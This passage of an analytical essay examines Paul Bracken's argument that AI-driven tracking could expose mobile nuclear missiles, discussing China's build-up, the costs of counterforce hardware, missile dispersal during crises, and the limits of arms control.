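The Cold War tracking successes that Long and Green describe are better evidence for the attacker. Like the work of Lieber and Press (2017), they are a good reason not to assume a force is safe just because it moves, but they don't show that an attacker could destroy every weapon at once.

Submarines make complete success even harder. According to Winter-Levy, one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be disastrous. AI might help pick out faint signals from sonar and other sensors, but seawater blocks radar and the oceans are noisy. Horowitz adds that watching even the narrow passages used by British and Chinese submarines would take a huge number of sensors, along with better batteries and smaller electronics. Bracken's argument is therefore strongest for Pakistan and North Korea, which depend heavily on land-based missiles,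 and weaker for Russia and China.

Instead of destroying every weapon, an attacker could try to stop the order to retaliate, but that might not work either. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to help ensure retaliation if its leaders were dead.

### China's build-up

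Bracken suggests that China is already building more nuclear weapons because it fears that its missiles are becoming easier to find. In May 2019, the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency forecast that China would double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. Bracken writes that this "may reflect" Beijing's understanding of how effective AI-directed search has become.

China's nuclear stockpile has grown faster than that forecast. The Pentagon put it in the low 200s in 2020, while *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post about AI and deterrence, puts it at about 600. The stockpile has therefore roughly tripled in well under a decade.

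Much of the expansion, however, is in silos. CSIS reports that China is building 350 new silo launchers by the 2030s and says silos are a poor way to survive a disarming strike. Building them is still consistent with Bracken's max-min model, in which better search can make silos a better purchase than trucks. An attacker that aimed two warheads at each new silo would use 700, nearly half of the 1,550 deployed strategic warheads that New START allowed the United States.

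The silos fit other explanations equally well. Some experts cited by CSIS think China wants great-power status, and others nuclear superiority. Defense Priorities (2022), a think tank that favors a restrained US foreign policy, argues that China wants to secure its second strike and avoid American coercion over Taiwan. Silos also suit a policy of launching on warning, before enemy warheads arrive, because their missiles can be ready to fire at short notice.

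Chinese writing partly supports Bracken. CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023) finds that Chinese authors expect a weaker nuclear power to upgrade its forces if a stronger one undermines its ability to retaliate. That is close to Bracken's mechanism, but it applies to missile defense and accurate weapons as much as to AI.

The timing of China's build-up is also hard for Bracken to explain. Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, modeled a Soviet first strike on China in 1984 and American first strikes in 2000 and 2010. China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured", yet it kept a small arsenal for decades, so vulnerability alone evidently wasn't enough to cause a build-up. China may have expanded its arsenal later because it saw the danger as greater, or because it had become richer and more ambitious. Fear that its missiles could be found could be part of the explanation,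 but this evidence doesn't show that AI was the main cause.

### If AI makes the hardware cheap

Most of the obstacles to a disarming strike are financial. An attacker with enough satellites could close the gaps in coverage, and one with enough interceptors could succeed even if it missed more launchers. Pimpale expects AI to make both large satellite constellations and large numbers of interceptors affordable. He expects this to happen in the mid-2030s, when AI could automate most of the engineering and office work that goes into military hardware.

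His article for AI Frontiers explains this with the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other spends to defeat it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender loses the spending contest. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the defender wins. A country with a large lead in AI could then attack first and shoot down any missiles that survived.

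Pimpale's figures don't quite support a tenfold cost reduction. He looks at two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. The other 31 to 51 percent is the direct cost of what they sell, including materials, components and factory labor. Even if AI made all the research and administration free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, direct costs would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale argues that components could become much cheaper. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out its orientation, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Savings on that scale are plausible for specialized electronics, but less so for propellant or launch operations.

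Speed matters as much as cost. Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead would need two to five years to become able to disarm its rivals. He concedes that defenders could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, but expects the attacker's AI to find ways around them faster than the defenders can adapt. This seems doubtful for some countermeasures. Better software can help distinguish a decoy from a launcher only if the sensors record some difference between them, and the attacker would still have to test its methods against an enemy trying to fool it.

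Horowitz is more skeptical of a disarming strike, but he accepts that the danger would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assumed. AI has already done so in at least one field. He cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected AI to take about 45 years to do mathematical research, but AI was making new mathematical discoveries within a decade. Progress in batteries, communications and the speed of weapons also matters, and doesn't automatically follow from progress in AI.

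Pimpale also describes a surprise attack in peacetime that would hardly need Bracken's tracking system. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, where an attacker can target them like any other fixed site. The attacker would have to hunt for launchers only if the defender had sent them into the field. It would still have to find the submarines at sea and hit everything else before the defender could respond.

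Governments may react long before anyone can carry out a disarming attack. Pimpale expects countries that fear falling behind to expand their arsenals and rely more on launching on warning. Horowitz thinks that states with little confidence that they could retaliate after a first strike, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, will be more tempted to automate parts of their nuclear forces, even if the automation is unreliable.

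## What happens in a crisis when missiles leave their bases

A mobile missile in its garrison is an easy target, so it protects a country only if the government sends it into the field before an attack. Bracken thinks that the order to disperse would be the most provocative decision a leader ever made, and that hardly anyone has studied it.

Bracken uses two countries, A and B, to explain the problem. During a period of tension, A strengthens its strike forces. B keeps its missiles and warheads together in lightly protected storage, where A could destroy them in one attack, perhaps without using nuclear weapons. Even if A has no plan to attack, B worries that such an easy target will change A's mind. But if B sends its missiles out, A may think that B is preparing to fire them.

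| | A holds back | A strikes |
|---|---|---|
| B stays put | Normal peacetime | B loses its deterrent |
| B disperses | Tension and the risk of accidents rise | A tries to disrupt an attack it thinks is coming |

In the top right cell, B's leader has miscalculated and is probably, in Bracken's words, "a dead bum". In the bottom left, B's missiles are safer, but an accidental launch is more likely. The bottom right cell matters most to his argument. He reasons that once B has dispersed its missiles, A is better off disrupting B's attack than waiting to suffer all of it.

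That is true only if A is fairly sure that B will attack. Suppose B has 50 missiles, and that *s* of them would survive a strike by A and hit A in retaliation. If A waits, it believes there is a probability *q* that B will fire all 50. Striking first then reduces the number of missiles A expects to suffer only if:

*q* > *s* / 50

Invented numbers show how much depends on A's ability to find the launchers.

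| B's missiles | Survivors if A strikes | How likely A must think an attack is |
|---|---|---|
| In their bases | 2 | Over 4% |
| Dispersed, A tracks them badly | 40 | Over 80% |
| Dispersed, A tracks them well | 10 | Over 20% |

Suppose A puts the chance that B will attack at 1 percent while B's missiles are in their bases, and at 25 percent once they leave. If A tracks the missiles badly, it should hold back in both cases. If it tracks them well, B's dispersal makes striking more attractive, because dispersal protects the missiles much less but alarms A just as much.

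Even then, A would have to accept the certainty of 10 nuclear explosions to avoid a one-in-four chance of 50. Few leaders would take that trade. Leaders might be more tempted to strike if they thought B would not answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons, which is one reason Bracken worries about conventional counterforce.

The most dangerous time may be when the missiles leave their bases. Bracken suggests that license plate readers could detect crews reporting for duty hours before any launcher moved. An attacker could use those hours to hit the bases or block the roads. Submarines already at sea avoid this problem because nobody has to order them out of port. Bracken says the British nuclear planners he spoke with in the 2000s wanted a deterrent that was "always on", partly to avoid the public dread that earlier alerts had caused.

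### The steps from storage to launch

Dispersal is not a single decision. Bracken describes a ladder of steps, each of which brings the force closer to firing.

| Step | What an observer might see | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Move the missiles | Launchers and support trucks on the roads | The missiles are harder to destroy |
| Move the warheads separately | Guarded convoys leaving storage | The warheads are more exposed to accidents and theft |
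| Bring the two closer together | A shrinking gap between the convoys | Launching takes less time |
| Fit the warheads | Crews working on missiles that are still horizontal | Crews have complete weapons |
| Send the unlocking codes | Unusual messages | Crews have weapons that will detonate |
| Let field commanders decide to fire | Perhaps nothing | Destroying headquarters no longer prevents retaliation |

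Bracken thinks many of the newer nuclear states have rules about how far apart missiles and warheads must be kept. A government might require at least 5 kilometers, then reduce this to 2, 1 or half a kilometer as war seemed more likely. He gives no evidence for these rules, but they would be a sensible way to limit the risk of an unauthorized launch.

The last step is the difficult decision of whether to let field commanders fire on their own authority. If they can't, an enemy may hope to prevent retaliation by destroying headquarters, but if they can, one frightened or mistaken officer could start a nuclear war. Bracken mentions an even more dangerous arrangement, in which crews fire unless they receive a coded signal at set intervals, say every two hours, so a broken radio could cause a launch.

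He says the right technology could detect all these steps. This is more plausible for the first four, which involve vehicles and people, than for the last two. Codes are short messages, and a government could give its commanders permission to fire long before a crisis. An observer might therefore follow every truck and still not know who could order a launch.

Because a rival can see many of the steps, a government can also use them to send messages. It might move its missiles to show resolve but leave the warheads in storage to show that it isn't about to attack. This works only if the rival understands the signals. A warhead convoy that stops 2 kilometers from a launcher could be keeping the usual safe distance or pausing before the crew fits the warhead.

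### Four ways a crisis could go

Bracken expects most nuclear crises to take place on these lower steps. He argues that North Korea might well be crazy enough to disperse its missiles, even if it would never launch a nuclear weapon, as people often say. He adds that dispersing them may be all it needs to do.

In Bracken's main scenario, North Korea holds a "noisy alert". It sends out a few launchers, perhaps without warheads, on roads that it knows American satellites are watching. The United States has to consider the danger to South Korea and Japan, and may back down in the dispute that started the crisis. He says South Africa had a similar strategy in the 1980s of moving its six nuclear bombs so that American intelligence would notice them.

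Better American tracking would help North Korea here, since the tactic works only if Washington sees the launchers. But North Korea might not be able to control what Washington sees. If launchers broke down and crews kept radioing for help, a token move could look like the start of a full dispersal. Bracken warns that a badly organized dispersal could persuade one side that war was coming even though neither wanted it.

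In another scenario, the attacker first strikes the launchers with conventional weapons and checks the damage. If some missiles have survived, it uses nuclear weapons against the areas where they might be. In his earlier article for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Bracken writes that the attacker could instead threaten a nuclear strike unless the other side surrendered. He argues that planners should therefore think of conventional and nuclear weapons as a sequence, not as alternatives.

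This makes a conventional strike much less safe than it looks. Checking the damage takes time, and the Scud hunt of 1991 showed how unreliable first reports can be. The defender knows a nuclear strike may be next, and so has a strong reason to fire its remaining missiles. A president who approved the conventional attack as the moderate option could face a decision about nuclear weapons within hours.

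A third country could also fake an alert. Bracken imagines China or Russia making North Korea appear to be dispersing its missiles, to distract the United States from a confrontation over Taiwan or the Baltic. Washington might feel that events were getting out of control and become more cautious. He notes that false alarms spread easily even in peacetime. In 2017 and 2018 there were mistaken reports of missiles heading for Hawaii and Guam, and Japanese television wrongly told people to take cover from a North Korean missile.

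An intelligence service that compared many independent sources would be harder to deceive than the public. The plan could also backfire. If the United States believed the fake, it might attack North Korea instead of backing down, and China would then have a war on its border.

The last danger is that alerts could spread beyond the region. News of a large dispersal would travel quickly on social media, and Bracken thinks countries elsewhere might then raise their own readiness. He doesn't work through an example, but South Asia is an obvious one. If India dispersed missiles because of a crisis with China, Pakistan would have to consider that some of them could also reach its territory.

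### The comparison with 1983

In his article for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Bracken argues that improved tracking could make the world more dangerous even if nobody used it to attack. He cites the early 1980s, when better missiles and submarine hunting, together with new work on missile defense, had given the United States a first-strike ability in theory. He says that in 1983 Soviet leaders believed the United States might attack and responded with several dangerous alert measures.

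Americans had reacted similarly when their own silos began to look vulnerable. Submarines at sea and dispersed bombers were still safe from Soviet missiles, so many experts saw little need to respond. The United States carried out a major nuclear build-up anyway. Bracken concludes that even a purely theoretical threat can drive an arms race.

The American example is stronger because the build-up is documented. Historians still disagree about how much Soviet leaders really feared an attack in 1983. Technology also wasn't the only cause of tension that year, since President Reagan was putting heavy political pressure on Moscow. Bracken accepts this and says the danger comes from political and technological trends combining. By that reasoning, better tracking of Chinese launchers would be most dangerous during a dispute over Taiwan, and much less so when relations were good.

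### What countries actually do with their missiles

Bracken claims that no country has ever dispersed its whole mobile missile force, and that no country in this century keeps nuclear warheads on its mobile missiles in peacetime.

The second claim is wrong about Russia. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026*, Russia has 198 mobile intercontinental missiles, with 558 warheads assigned to them. Of the 1,092 warheads for all its intercontinental missiles, about 200 are in storage and the rest are on the missiles. The stored warheads seem to belong to the SS-18, a silo missile. Russia has 40 SS-18s, and each can carry ten warheads but probably carries only five, which would account for all 200 in storage and leave the mobile missiles with their full load. Even if all 200 were meant for mobile missiles, the other 358 warheads assigned to those missiles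 would still be mounted on them.

Elsewhere in his report, Bracken says only that "nearly all" countries with mobile missiles store the warheads separately from the missiles, which is closer to the truth. Russia does this for its shorter-range missiles. But its mobile intercontinental missiles have already completed several steps of his ladder on an ordinary day, so a rival would get fewer warnings before a launch.

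Russia also moves its mobile missiles regularly. Litnarovych reports in *Russia Tests Nuclear Forces With Yars Missile Patrols* that one missile formation sent launchers onto combat patrol routes in a scheduled exercise. The headline raises the possibility that this was a warning to NATO, which shows how easily people can mistake a routine exercise for a signal. Khomenko describes larger exercises in *Russia Drills Yars Nuclear Missiles in Siberia*, in which launchers moved to new patrol areas. None of these exercises was a full dispersal, so Bracken's first claim may still be right, but sending out some launchers is normal practice for Russia.

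China is closer to Bracken's description, though this may be changing. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that China has about 620 warheads and stores the vast majority of them away from their launchers. They also cite the Pentagon's view that a few mobile battalions may now carry warheads during peacetime exercises. China may have deployed up to 34 warheads across all its forces, including submarines.

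India may be moving in the same direction at sea. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, estimates that India may have put a few warheads on one submarine, according to The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse*. India is also placing missiles in sealed canisters, which could make it easier to keep warheads attached to the missiles.

The crises between India and Pakistan are the closest real cases to Bracken's scenarios. During their 1999 war in Kargil, a district of Kashmir, American officials believed that Pakistan was preparing its nuclear missiles for possible use. Bruce Riedel, an adviser to President Clinton, later wrote that Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, seemed taken aback when Clinton raised this with him. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's army chief, denied that the army had made any such preparations. If Riedel was right, Pakistan's missile force had begun moving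 to higher alert, possibly without Sharif's knowledge. A rival could then have mistaken the army's precautions for a message from the government.

In May 2025, India and Pakistan fought again. SIPRI found that some strikes hit sites believed to have nuclear-related roles, but that both sides took steps to prevent escalation, according to Gujarat Samachar's *Global nuclear arsenal modernisation accelerates as arms control weakens*. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, and the defense minister then said no meeting had taken place. The announcement looks like the kind of nuclear signaling Bracken expects, but Pakistan could make it without moving a missile. The fighting ended after four days, so it doesn't show what either country would do in a longer war.

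### When dispersal might calm a crisis

Bracken briefly acknowledges that dispersal could strengthen deterrence, but the case for this is better than he suggests. If A can't find B's missiles after they leave their bases, A has much less to gain by striking. B also becomes less afraid of losing its missiles, so it can wait to find out whether a warning of attack is real before deciding to fire. Dispersing early in a crisis, with the warheads still in storage, would probably be less alarming than rushing everything out at the last minute, but the stored warheads would remain an easy target.

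The best historical evidence comes from American bombers. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States moved bombers to other airfields, including Logan Airport in Boston, and kept some in the air. Bracken says this was the only time the Air Force carried out its full plans for dispersal and airborne alert. Yet he later compares a missile dispersal to an emergency launch of bombers and says that neither side ever did this in the Cold War because it was "far too provocative and risky".

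Bracken may mean that nobody ever launched the whole bomber force at once to escape an attack. If so, the two passages don't contradict each other, but moving bombers to other airfields would be a more useful comparison because it is much more like moving missiles out of their garrisons. The United States moved bombers this way in 1962, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

The Soviet Union had good reason not to, however, because it had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and couldn't have found the dispersed bombers. The Cuban crisis therefore suggests that dispersal can be safe when the other side can't find what has moved. Better tracking would remove that condition, and Bracken points out that in a future crisis, a major power might be able to locate the dispersed missiles and destroy them with conventional weapons. Airborne alert also had its own dangers, as several B-52s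 crashed while carrying nuclear weapons.

### How hard should the United States hunt?

Bracken places American policy options on a spectrum from no hunt for mobile missiles to an all-out hunt. He says that with no hunt, the United States would in effect accept that North Korea could inflict unacceptable nuclear damage on it. He thinks this would greatly restrict what the United States could do in East Asia.

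China and Russia would respond to an all-out hunt for North Korea's missiles, because they would see that the same satellites, drones and software could find their own launchers. If Washington openly declared an all-out effort against Chinese and Russian missiles, Bracken thinks a nuclear arms race would be nearly certain. He believes the United States is already moving toward a serious hunt, driven by engineers and military officers trying to solve immediate problems, with little direction from political leaders.

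Bracken rejects both extremes but doesn't say where between them the United States should stop. The United States would find it hard to choose a point that worried only North Korea. Weapons based near the Korean peninsula might threaten North Korea more than Russia, but software that can recognize one country's launchers could probably learn to recognize another's.

Bracken bases his case for restraint on the Cold War. He argues that the arms race could have been much worse if the superpowers had put nuclear weapons in space, tampered with each other's warning satellites or attacked each other's nuclear command systems. The United States built up its forces as fast as it could in the 1950s and became interested in arms control only in the following decade. Bracken would like governments to take an interest sooner this time. He quotes Herman Kahn's view in 1960 that the real purpose of arms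 control was to "buy time", even if nobody yet knew how to use that time.

Bracken admits that he has no plan for keeping the hunt from making nuclear rivalry worse. Traditional treaties would be difficult because, as he writes in his Foreign Policy Research Institute article, much of the technology is central to modern business. Governments could restrict highly enriched uranium because it had no commercial market, but they can't do the same with cameras, phones and data analysis. Inspections would also be difficult, since a satellite picture of a data center doesn't show what its computers are doing. Countries could still agree not to interfere with each other's warning satellites, and they would notice a violation. A country would find it much harder to prove that it had stopped training software to find its rivals' missiles.
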